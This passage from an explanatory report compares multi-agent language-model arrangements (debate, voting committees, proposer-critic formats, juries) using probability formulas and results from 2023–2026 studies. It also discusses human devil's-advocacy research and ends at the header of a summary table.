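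A series of debates can include all four answers. A knockout has two debates and then a final between the winners. In a ladder, the first debate is between the two least likely answers, the second is between the winner and the 30% answer, and the third is between the winner of the second and the 40% answer.

A proposer-critic format can also test the answers one at a time, starting with the most likely, until the judge accepts one. The next table assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally likely in every debate. In the proposer-critic format, a judge who is right 80% of the time accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones.

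| Arrangement | Exchanges | Accuracy if the judge is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the judge is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top answer | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| One debate between the top two | 1 | 56% | 42% |
| Knockout | 3 | 64% | 36% |
| Ladder | 3 | 67% | 41% |
| Proposer-critic, one answer at a time | About 2 on average | 66% | 40% |

Every way of including all four answers beats a single debate if the judge is good, but none does if the judge is poor. With a poor judge, a knockout is worse than not debating, because the right answer has to win two debates that are judged unreliably. A knockout beats a single debate only if the judge is right more than 70% of the time. The threshold for a ladder is lower, about 62%, because the most likely answer has to win only once.

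Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, address the missing answer in a different way. In their system, LASE, a leader answers first and consults other agents one at a time if any part of its answer looks uncertain. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this raises accuracy by at least

P(U) × ρ × δ

where P(U) is the share of questions on which the leader is uncertain, ρ is the chance that a consulted agent has the right answer, and δ is how much seeing it improves the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. If no other agent ever has the right answer, the guaranteed gain is zero. The proof also assumes that consulting an agent without the right answer does no harm on average, which a designer would need to test.

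With Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE scored 87.2% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 80.0% for a single answer and 86.4% for a vote among seven. It used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote. Across two models, accuracy fell to 30.4% when the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities exceeded 1 bit. Yoa and colleagues interpret this as ignorance and argue that debate is most useful at intermediate uncertainty, although neither their trigger nor the proposed rule has an upper limit.

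The four-answer example also assumes a known probability that each answer is right. The share of samples that give an answer is a poor estimate of that probability. In Hu and colleagues' test, when all three of Llama's samples agreed, the answer was right only 52% of the time.

The right answer may also be missing from the samples. A debate with assigned sides would still pick a wrong answer as the winner. In the proposer-critic format, a judge with an 80% chance of rejecting each wrong answer would reject all four in 41% of such cases, and the system could then search for more information or tell the user that it has no answer.

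## How does a committee of models reach an answer?

The proposed rule sends every question that is neither paradoxical nor highly uncertain to a committee. Each member first answers without seeing the others' work. Each then receives the others' answers and reasoning in its prompt and writes a revised answer. This exchange can happen several times. At the end, the system counts votes, checks that the members agree, or has a model combine their answers.

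Du and colleagues tested this procedure in 2023 with copies of GPT-3.5. In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems and another 595. After reading the second copy's work, the first corrected the number of rubies to 140 but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. In the next round it reached the right answer, 595.

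| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67% | 77% |
| Vote among three copies | 69% | 81% |
| Discussion among three copies | 82% | 85% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so discussion's four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could easily be due to chance. Discussion also used at least twice as many model calls as voting. But it sometimes reached the right answer when every copy had started with a wrong one, which a vote among the first answers could not have done.

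Sometimes the copies agreed on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it. Prompts that made them less likely to change their answers delayed agreement but led to better final answers. Quick agreement is therefore a poor sign that a committee can stop debating.

A committee that never agrees usually decides by vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a variant that weights each vote by the member's stated confidence. If two members choose A with 40% confidence each and a third chooses B with 90%, A wins a plain vote but B wins the weighted one, by 0.9 to 0.8. In the comparison the review describes, weighted voting did slightly better than plain voting, but only after the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to be more realistic.

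### When is the majority right?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, choose between two answers, and each has the same chance, p, of being right, independently of the others. The probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. With five members who are each right 60% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to about 68%.

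| Members | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can improve accuracy even if each member is wrong more often than right, as long as their mistakes differ. If each of five members is right 40% of the time and their other votes are spread evenly over three wrong answers, the right answer wins about 51% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins.

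The calculation depends on the members making independent mistakes, which copies of one model rarely do. Suppose five members are each right 60% of the time, but they all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 64% of the time instead of 68%. Adding more such members could never raise this above 80%, because on half of the questions the group would still be no better than one member.

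Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, use a formula that makes this limit easy to see. If each of K members is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

A committee of K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent members would have the same variance. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the five-member committee has the same variance as about 1.7 independent members. Adding more members can never reduce the variance below that of two independent ones.

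### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

*Debate or Vote* gives a mathematical reason to expect that it doesn't. It treats each committee member as an urn of balls. Suppose each of five members starts with three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong", and answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so each is right 60% of the time. After reading all five answers, including its own, each member adds one matching ball per answer to its urn.

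If all five answers were right, the urn now holds eight right balls out of ten, and the member's chance of being right rises to 80%. If only one was right, the chance falls to 40%. On average, three of the five are right, which leaves six right balls out of ten, so the expected chance is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. If pₜ is a member's chance of being right after round t, then

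E[pₜ] = pₜ₋₁

where E is the expected value given everything up to the previous round. Discussion can even weaken the final vote slightly. In this example, a vote before the discussion is right 68.3% of the time and a vote after one exchange 66.7%, because all five urns have moved in the same direction.

The proof assumes that each member is as likely to be right as the average member it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read one another. The proof also assumes that members count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A wrong answer with an obvious mistake in its working adds one ball, just like a right answer with a proof. If members can tell good reasoning from bad, right answers will influence members more and discussion can raise accuracy. The theorem therefore describes committees whose members only copy one another, and experiments are needed to show how close real committees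 come to that.

The researchers tested committees of five models on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and which responses people prefer. The table shows average accuracy. In the sparse version, each model read only some of the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
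| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse links, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse links, five rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |

A plain vote had the highest average score for both models. The largest gap was in arithmetic, where the Qwen committee scored 99% by voting but 67% after five rounds of fully connected discussion, below the 81% of a single member. Given the size of that drop, the discussion was probably harmful rather than neutral. Discussion did slightly better than voting on some question sets, including medicine and common sense with Qwen.

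The researchers also tried to make discussion favour correct answers. When a program stopped members from changing correct answers, the Qwen committee's average rose to about 83%, but this method requires having the correct answers in advance. A practical substitute let members keep an answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In runs done for this comparison, that raised the two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote.

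Discussion can help much more on logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* used committees, mostly of three models, to solve the puzzles about knights, knaves and spies mentioned earlier. The members discussed one person in the puzzle at a time, and each could revise its answer before moving on. In puzzles with six people, the average member's accuracy rose from 27% to 56%, and the committee's from 6% to 47%.

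Neither of the theorem's assumptions fits this experiment well, because many of the committees mixed strong and weak models, and members could check claims against the puzzle's rules. The first vote was less accurate than the average member, probably because two weak members could outvote a strong one. Some of the improvement may also come from working through the puzzle person by person, which a single model could do alone. Still, the members clearly did more than trade answers at random.

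### How members influence one another

Being open to others' answers can help a member correct a mistake, but it can also lead it into one. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models how repeated answers can outweigh a member's own view of a question. Each reply shifts the member's odds towards the ideas that make that reply more likely. Suppose a member initially favours the right idea by 3 to 1, but five other replies are each twice as likely under a wrong idea. Together, the replies multiply the odds of the wrong idea by 32, making them 32 to 3 in its favour. The five replies count as separate pieces of evidence, even if they all come from copies with the same misconception.

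Estornell and Liu called this an echo chamber. They proved that the more identical models a committee has, the less likely another round is to change the leading idea. If that idea is a misconception the models share, adding members makes it harder to correct.

To test the effect, they gave models 11 prepared replies and varied how many supported a particular answer. Models were more likely to repeat the answer when more replies supported it. Passing on only the five most different replies reduced this tendency. They combined this with two other changes, keeping the replies most relevant to the question and correcting misconceptions between rounds. Together, the three changes raised the accuracy of six copies of GPT-3.5 from 63% with ordinary discussion to 69% on questions designed to draw out common falsehoods.

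On the logic puzzles, members who started a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those who started in a wrong majority reached the right answer far less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. These rare recoveries contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

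Committees also did better when the members' first answers had no clear majority, after controlling for the accuracy of those answers. This complicates the proposed rule, which would move such questions from the committee to debate. Larger committees did better too, but the experiment enlarged them by adding the strongest model, so the improvement may have come more from that model's ability than from the committee's size.

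Newer models can be much less likely to change their positions. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, published in September 2026, studied groups of two and three models discussing 50 opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others mixed different models. Each turn came with an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

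Tone had a large effect on what members wrote. They strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet 92% to 97% of their final answers to the original question matched their first ones.

In another test, the researchers secretly told one member to oppose the other. The share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but members changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did agree less strongly with its original wording after the forced opposition, scoring 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.8 after a meaningless filler message.

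The members' tendency to keep their answers is consistent with the conformity in the logic puzzles. Opinion questions have no proof that could make a member change its answer, and many members probably agreed from the start. The researchers also suggest that members keep their answers because those with the same prompt and similar knowledge have little new information to offer one another. They recommend giving members different information or tools instead of just telling them to disagree, but have not tested this directly.

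Recording each member's answer before and after the discussion helps a designer see what the transcript may obscure. Members may raise many objections without anyone changing position, or one may give up a correct answer during a discussion full of polite agreement.

### Committees that check other models' work

Committees can also assess existing answers. The committees described here examine the work directly, whereas the panels in the experiments by Carro and colleagues had two opposing debaters to guide them.

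Laddha and colleagues had 16 small models judge whether other models' answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions were right. The judges could see a reference answer. Phi-4, the best single judge, was right 89.55% of the time across 64,824 verdicts. The researchers then tried every jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, a difference well within the margin of error. It did little better than Phi-4 because the judges shared most of their mistakes.

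Discussion made the verdicts worse. Three copies of Qwen3-4B that criticised and revised one another's verdicts scored 87.0%, while one copy alone scored 87.8%. The best mixed group scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges too little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread more easily than a correction.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) got better results on a harder task, finding the faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each juror first listed the faults it found. In one version, a model then merged the lists. In another, the jurors discussed the lists under a moderator that could see the conversation but not the problem or the solution.

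The researchers scored the jurors by balanced F1,

balanced F1 = 2rs / (r + s)

where r is the share of faulty steps that a juror finds and s is the share of sound steps that it leaves alone. The score is low if either share is low, so a juror gains nothing by flagging everything.

| Jury | Best single juror | Jury after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 72.5 |
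| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

The jury of gpt-oss copies scored higher than Opus 4.6 working alone, which scored 73.7. For 200 solutions, the jury cost $12.35 and Opus cost $79.13. Merging the lists without discussion cost $6.50 and scored 80.3. On a second set of 1,226 solutions, the same kind of jury scored 5.8 points above its best member after discussion, a smaller gain than on the first set.

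Most of the gain came from pooling the faults that jurors found. Keeping every fault that any juror listed did better than discussion for two of the six juries tested and worse for four. A majority vote scored roughly 9 to 26 points below discussion because jurors rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

Majority voting is poorly suited to finding faults. If each of three jurors has an independent 40% chance of noticing a fault, a majority will notice it only 35% of the time, but at least one will notice it 78% of the time. Keeping every reported fault also increases false alarms. If each juror independently flags 5% of sound steps by mistake, about 14% of those steps will end up on the combined list. Someone then has to check the list, and discussion is more useful for that than for repeating a verdict the jurors already agree on.

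### Different models and fewer links

The formula for correlated errors explains why a committee usually gains more from different models than from extra copies of one model. If errors have a correlation of 0.8 between copies and 0.2 between models from different developers, five copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent members, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 1.25. Three models from different developers are equivalent to about 2.1.

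This advantage can disappear if the other models are much weaker. Suppose one member is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors. Their majority is right only 74% of the time, so the strongest member would do better alone. Estornell and Liu saw a similar loss in practice. Six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88% on arithmetic after discussion, while three copies of GPT-3.5 and three of the weaker Mistral 7B scored 56%. In the logic puzzles, a mix of strong models did modestly better than copies of one strong model, but a varied group of weak models still did poorly.

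Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to add variety than using different models. Du and colleagues told copies of GPT-3.5 to answer exam questions as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%.

Wang and colleagues also show that copies of the same model can be useful. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b improved by 13 points because they happened to detect different faults. Extra copies help when a model's mistakes vary from run to run, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. Before paying for another model, a designer can estimate which is the case by comparing the members' errors on questions with known answers.

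Sparse links can reduce the computation a discussion needs. A committee of eight has 56 one-way links if every member reads all the others, but only 16 if each reads two others. Sparse links may also slow the spread of a mistake, since fewer members see it at once. In the *Debate or Vote* results above, sparse committees were about as accurate as fully connected ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, tested whether a committee needs an elaborate method for deciding which answers each model reads. Eight copies of GPT-4o mini answered questions from five sets, and each copy read two others' answers per round. After 14 rounds, average accuracy was 76.9% when the two were chosen at random, and 76.3% both when the copies were linked in a fixed ring and when a learned method chose the links. The differences were too small and inconsistent to favour any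 of the three methods.

Stopping after three rounds saved far more tokens. The random arrangement scored 77.3% and used about 12,400 tokens per question instead of 57,400, a reduction of 78%. The members answer independently in the first round, so they had exchanged messages only twice. The experiment did not include a fully connected committee, so the saving comes from the shorter discussion, not the sparse links.

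## When does a debate do better than a committee?

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and split four to one. A vote gives the majority four times the weight of the minority. If the agents discuss the question before voting, most of the arguments they read support the majority's answer. A debate gives both answers the same number of speeches, and the judge doesn't need to know how many agents preferred each.

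A debate ignores how many agents support each answer, which can be good evidence. If five agents make independent mistakes and are each right 60% of the time, a four-to-one majority is right 77% of the time. A judge who hears only the arguments has to be right more often than that to improve on the vote. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the count is much weaker evidence, and a vote can discard a correct minority answer that a debate would have put before the judge.

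*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter is right. Three models from different developers answered 1,754 questions and discussed them for two rounds. After the discussion, they split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone member was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Majority voting got 74.3% of all the questions right. Picking the right answer whenever any member held it would have raised that to 84.3%.

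A judge might recover some of those ten points, but the model judge in this experiment overturned so many correct majorities after reading the discussions that accuracy fell below that of the plain vote. A small statistical classifier did better, using clues such as whether the lone member kept its position and brought in new arguments. Among its reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. That figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues set the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions to get the largest gain on those same questions. The test also wasn't quite a one-versus-one debate, because two of the three agents spoke for the majority and the judge still heard more from that side.

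Committees can lose information as well as answers. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied discussions of ethical questions and news stories in three families of models, and found that up to 72% of the facts that mattered to an issue dropped out as the members converged. A debate may preserve more facts, because each debater has a reason to keep mentioning those that help its side. But each also has a reason to leave out those that hurt its case, and nobody seems to have directly compared how much information debates and committees lose.

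### Both arrangements on the same questions

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested one open model, Pangu-7B, in several arrangements. One was the sequential debate described earlier, and another was a committee whose aggregator chose the most common answer. In a third, one agent criticised and revised a first solution with no opponent.

| Task | One answer | Committee | Debate | Criticise and revise |
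|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 61.7% | 62.1% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| School science | 86.9% | 90.3% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Programming | 84.1% | 85.4% | 78.7% | 89.0% |

Debate came last on all three tasks. The committee's lead on the programming set was only 11 problems out of 164, but its lead on the arithmetic set was 181 out of 1,319, which is far too large to be chance. The researchers measured computing effort but did not equalise it. On the science questions, debate used the most tokens of any arrangement, so more computing would probably not have changed the result.

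On the programming problems, turning on the model's built-in reasoning worked better than any of these arrangements, raising the accuracy of a single answer to 95.7%.

Li and colleagues, a different team, compared the two arrangements on more models in *M3MAD-Bench*. They used Liang and colleagues' debate method and a committee with three members and two rounds. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of text questions, with 500 questions sampled from each of the larger sets.

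| Model | Vote among five samples | Committee of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

Across the 35 combinations of model and question set, debate beat the committee in one and tied it in another. The committee also had the higher average for every model on questions with images. The team used each method's published settings instead of matching computing effort, but the committee, with six answers, did not have a larger budget than a full debate, with six speeches and a verdict.

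These results support the proposed rule's use of a committee for ordinary questions, but they provide less evidence about uncertain ones. The closest match to uncertain questions is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that every model usually got wrong. The committee's lead averaged only about 2 percentage points on GPQA, compared with about 9 across all seven sets. As in the test by Hu and colleagues, debate may have done less harm because there were fewer right answers to overturn. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, which leaves little room for debate to lower a score of about 30%.

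The gap between committee and debate also depends on model strength. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.6% in a committee and 40.6% in a debate, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 84.2% and 80.4%. All five models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap might be smaller today.

### Twelve ways to design software

Many practical tasks, unlike exam questions, have no single right answer. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared 12 arrangements for writing a software design, such as a plan for a billing system. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and in some arrangements gpt-oss-120b, a model from another developer, reviewed them. Three models then scored each design from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

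| Arrangement | Combined score | Cost per design |
|---|---|---|
| One designer, with a critic who demands rewrites | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| One designer, with a reviewer from another developer | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| One designer, with three specialist reviewers | 4.55 | $0.18 |
| One designer, no review | 4.51 | $0.08 |
| Debate | 4.35 | $0.15 |
| Three designs merged with the scoring guide | 4.33 | $0.34 |
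| Three designs merged without it | 3.75 | $0.34 |

Debate came ninth of the 12 designs. Kanamarlapudi and K recommend it for its quality per dollar, but one unreviewed design scored higher and cost about half as much.

The clearest case of a debate beating a committee is its win over the merged designs, which are the closest thing here to a committee that ends by synthesis. Debate beat them at less than half the cost, though partly because the designs were merged badly. The merging model read about 25,000 tokens of designs and wrote only about 5,000, so whole sections disappeared. Debate's lead over the best merged version is also fragile. The reported difference of 0.092 points (p = 0.031) matches the scores from gpt-oss alone. On the combined score the gap is 0.027, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the merged design.

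The top-ranked arrangement has a critic that opposes the designer but offers no rival design. The critic rejects weak sections and tells the designer to replace them instead of patching them. An earlier version, in which the critic could only accept or reject the design, came eighth. Criticism seems to help with this kind of task if it tells the designer what to do, while defending a second design against the first seems to add little. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three scoring models ranked the demanding critic first, but in their table only Claude Opus 4.6 did. No person checked the scores, and the budgets differed, so the order of the top few arrangements is uncertain.

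### Legal questions and causal questions

Two other studies are often relevant to this choice, but each tests only part of it. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for a committee to reach a decision. For each of 264 yes-or-no questions, three copies of a model, each playing a different legal expert, read an article of the Japanese Civil Code and decided whether a statement followed from it. They either talked until they agreed or voted after a fixed number of rounds.

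| Model | Vote among three samples, no discussion | Discussion, then vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Discussion helped two models and hurt the other two. It also had a larger budget, since several rounds among three members take more model calls than three samples. The vote without discussion was a weak baseline, because a temperature of 0.1 makes repeated samples nearly identical and so left little disagreement for the vote to resolve.

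One of the failures shows what a separate judge might add. All three members correctly said it followed from the law that someone who holds property as security pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the next round, one objected that the article did not mention contracts, and the other two conceded. In a debate, one model would have defended the original answer to the end, but a judge convinced by the objection would have made the same mistake.

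Nguyen and colleagues also found that for models of middling ability, committees were right about 70% of the time when unanimous but only 48% when split, which happened on about a quarter of questions. On a yes-or-no question, 48% is no better than tossing a coin, so debating the split cases would risk little accuracy. If the judge were right on 60% of them, overall accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points. Debating the unanimous cases too would risk lowering their 70% accuracy. *L-MAD* recommends sending split cases to a human expert and does not test a judged debate.

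*CRAwDAD*, which Vamosi and Forkert presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, studied two agents without a committee or a judge. Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size worked through 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether a student would have scored lower without coffee. One model answered and the other looked for mistakes. If they disagreed, each could reply once more and change its position.

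Debating each other raised the accuracy of both models, from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3, the stronger one, and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek. Both gained most on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. Qwen3's accuracy on these rose from 71.5% to 80.4%.

Vamosi and Forkert compare the debate's results with each model's own answer before the exchange, so they show that two models together did better than either alone, but not that they did better than a committee or a vote among several samples. They list three agents and a separate judge among the tests they had no time to run, because the main experiment had already taken 380 hours. The method needs few answers for a multi-agent system, since it stops after two when the models agree and after four at most. Only 148 questions, or 1.5%, ended without agreement.

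### Does the opposition have to be competitive?

Two cooperating agents seem to do much better than agents debating assigned sides. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference with two agents in each version. The agents looked for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. In the competitive version, they defended opposite verdicts before a judge. In the consensus version, they tried to agree. In the collaborative version, each added evidence the other had missed and conceded correct points, and then a judge decided.

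The researchers scored the results with

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is the share of reported mistakes that are real and R is the share of real mistakes that the system reports. The formula penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. If P is 0.9 and R is 0.5, the score is 0.55, but if P is 0.5 and R is 0.9, it is 0.78.

Across four pairings, each run ten times, the competitive version's average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for consensus and 0.79 to 0.84 for collaboration. GPT-4o mini scored 0.81 without a partner. In the transcripts, competitive debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims. Consensus partners repeated each other and dropped objections.

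Part of the gap arose because the competitive version held a debate even when both models had started with the same verdict, so one of them had to argue against its own view. When Chen and colleagues limited debates to cases of real disagreement, the competitive version improved but still did worse than collaboration. Changing the judge also moved the competitive score by 23 points on a scale of 100, compared with 0.03 points for the collaborative one. The choice of judge therefore matters much more when a designer assigns opposing sides.

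### Comparisons with equal computing effort

Chen and colleagues also gave the versions equal numbers of model calls on school mathematics.

| Calls per question | One model, voting among samples | Consensus | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 87.8% | 47.4% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 87.8% | 56.4% |

With four calls, debate and consensus performed about equally well. With more calls, debate's performance fell sharply, which suggests that the extra rounds gave the debaters more chances to confuse the judge. This is the closest available comparison with matched budgets, but the consensus group had only two members, so it was not a full committee.

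A committee's advantage can also shrink when the methods it is compared with get the same computing budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a committee of three agents talking for three rounds with nine independent samples from the same model, using 23 small models. The committee beat a single answer on three of four tasks. It never beat a vote among the nine samples, which was 2.3 percentage points more accurate on common-sense questions.

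*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) found the opposite for a committee that prunes its discussion. Grok, GPT and Mistral models discussed each question for three rounds, and the researchers compared them with a vote among enough independent samples to match the committee's cost. The pruned committee beat voting on every set of questions, even when all the votes came from Grok, the strongest of the three. The difference may come from the pruning, the stronger models or the mix of developers.

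If one member is much stronger than the rest, a system can save more tokens by asking only that member. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), three agents talking for five rounds used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to the stronger model. Even in its most accurate round, the group was more accurate than that single call in only three of nine pairings.

### Structured opposition among people

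Management researchers have compared similar arrangements in groups of people since the 1970s. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup recommends a plan and another argues for a different plan based on opposite assumptions, much like a debate. In devil's advocacy, the second subgroup only criticises the first one's plan, like the critic in a proposer-critic debate. A consensus group discusses the problem until its members agree.

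*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus on a business problem. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus and exposed better assumptions, with dialectical inquiry doing best on assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again.

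*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an unchallenged expert's report, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. An unchallenged expert is closer to a consultant than to a committee, so this result mainly supports adding a critic. It also resembles the result of the software experiment, where a demanding critic did better than a debate between rival positions.

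Whether the opponent believes what they argue seems to matter. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups in which someone held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people who had to argue against their beliefs gave weaker or more superficial arguments.

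### Why two partisans may find more evidence

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to employ opposing advocates even if a neutral investigator would be honest. In its model, the decision maker cannot see how hard anyone searches for evidence and can pay people only according to the final decision.

For example, a city could widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. If evidence turns up for only one change, the city will make that change. If evidence turns up for both or for neither, the city will leave the road alone. Each search takes effort worth £1,000 and has a 20% chance of finding evidence.

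Suppose the city hires one investigator and pays a bonus if the road changes. A bonus for leaving it alone would reward someone who never searched. One search gives a 20% chance of a change. Searching on both sides raises this only to 32%, because two successful searches cancel out. The second search costs the investigator £1,000 and adds 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £8,333 to make it worthwhile. The city then expects to pay about £2,667 for £2,000 of work. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides will also be tempted to hide the evidence for one of them.

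Suppose the city hires one advocate for widening and one for narrowing, and pays a bonus to whichever one wins. If both search, each has a 16% chance of being the only one to find evidence. A bonus of £6,250 is enough to make each search worthwhile, and the expected cost is £2,000 in total. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus could persuade the single investigator to do both, but the advocates would still search.

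This argument assumes that people can hide evidence but not invent it. Chen and colleagues assume nearly the opposite in their theory of debate. They treat the speeches as cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and prove nothing by themselves. The debaters may then settle into speeches unrelated to the truth, in which case the judge learns nothing from them.

Chen and colleagues use this to rank debate below consensus and collaboration. But they judge debate by its worst stable outcome and the other two by their best. Agents who gain only by agreeing could also settle on an empty message, so the ranking does not prove that competition is worse. Together, the two theories suggest that opponents are useful when they have to produce something the judge can verify, and much less useful when they only have to sound right.

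### What may not carry over to models

The economic argument applies most naturally to training, where a judge's verdict can work like the bonus. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained quoted more, which is consistent with the argument. A debater that is only prompted receives no such bonus. A designer can also ask one model to list the evidence on both sides, without rewarding it more for the second search.

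The research on groups concerns people with different experience, whereas two copies of a model have the same knowledge. The human groups also worked on business decisions, which observers rated for quality, while most experiments with models use questions with known answers. The advantage of opposition may therefore depend on the task as much as on who performs it. People can also agree out of politeness or fear of a superior. Models follow majorities too, but probably for other reasons, so a remedy for one may not work for the other.

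Assigned roles cause problems for models as well as for people, but the effect depends on the role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned models to defend or attack political statements. One contradicting fact was enough to make the defender abandon its role, but the attacker kept to its role 78% of the time even when the facts supported the statement. A debater may therefore stop defending a false answer, which helps the judge, but keep attacking a true one.

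Models may make better critics of people than of one another. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes work by Chiang and colleagues, who added a language model as devil's advocate to human teams predicting risks. The model led the teams to examine the information more closely and, under some conditions, to make better decisions. The model and the people probably knew different things.

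### Conditions that favour each arrangement

The proposed rule chooses between debate and committee before any model has answered. A system could instead start small and add agents only when it needs them. *HCP-MAD* (2026) has two different models check whether they agree, lets them argue if they don't, and calls in more agents to vote only if the argument ends in deadlock. This is nearly the reverse of the proposed rule, because the hardest questions go to the larger group. It would also be reasonable for a committee to vote first and send only its split decisions to a debate. The *L-MAD* results make that attractive for yes-or-no questions, but the failed judge in *Minority Sentinel* suggests that the debate would need a good judge.

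In the table below, "experimental" means a study has compared the two arrangements or close versions of them. "Theoretical" means the advantage follows from a model with stated assumptions, and "plausible" means the reasoning fits related evidence but no study has tested it directly.

| Condition | Arrangement it favours | Support |
|---|---|---|
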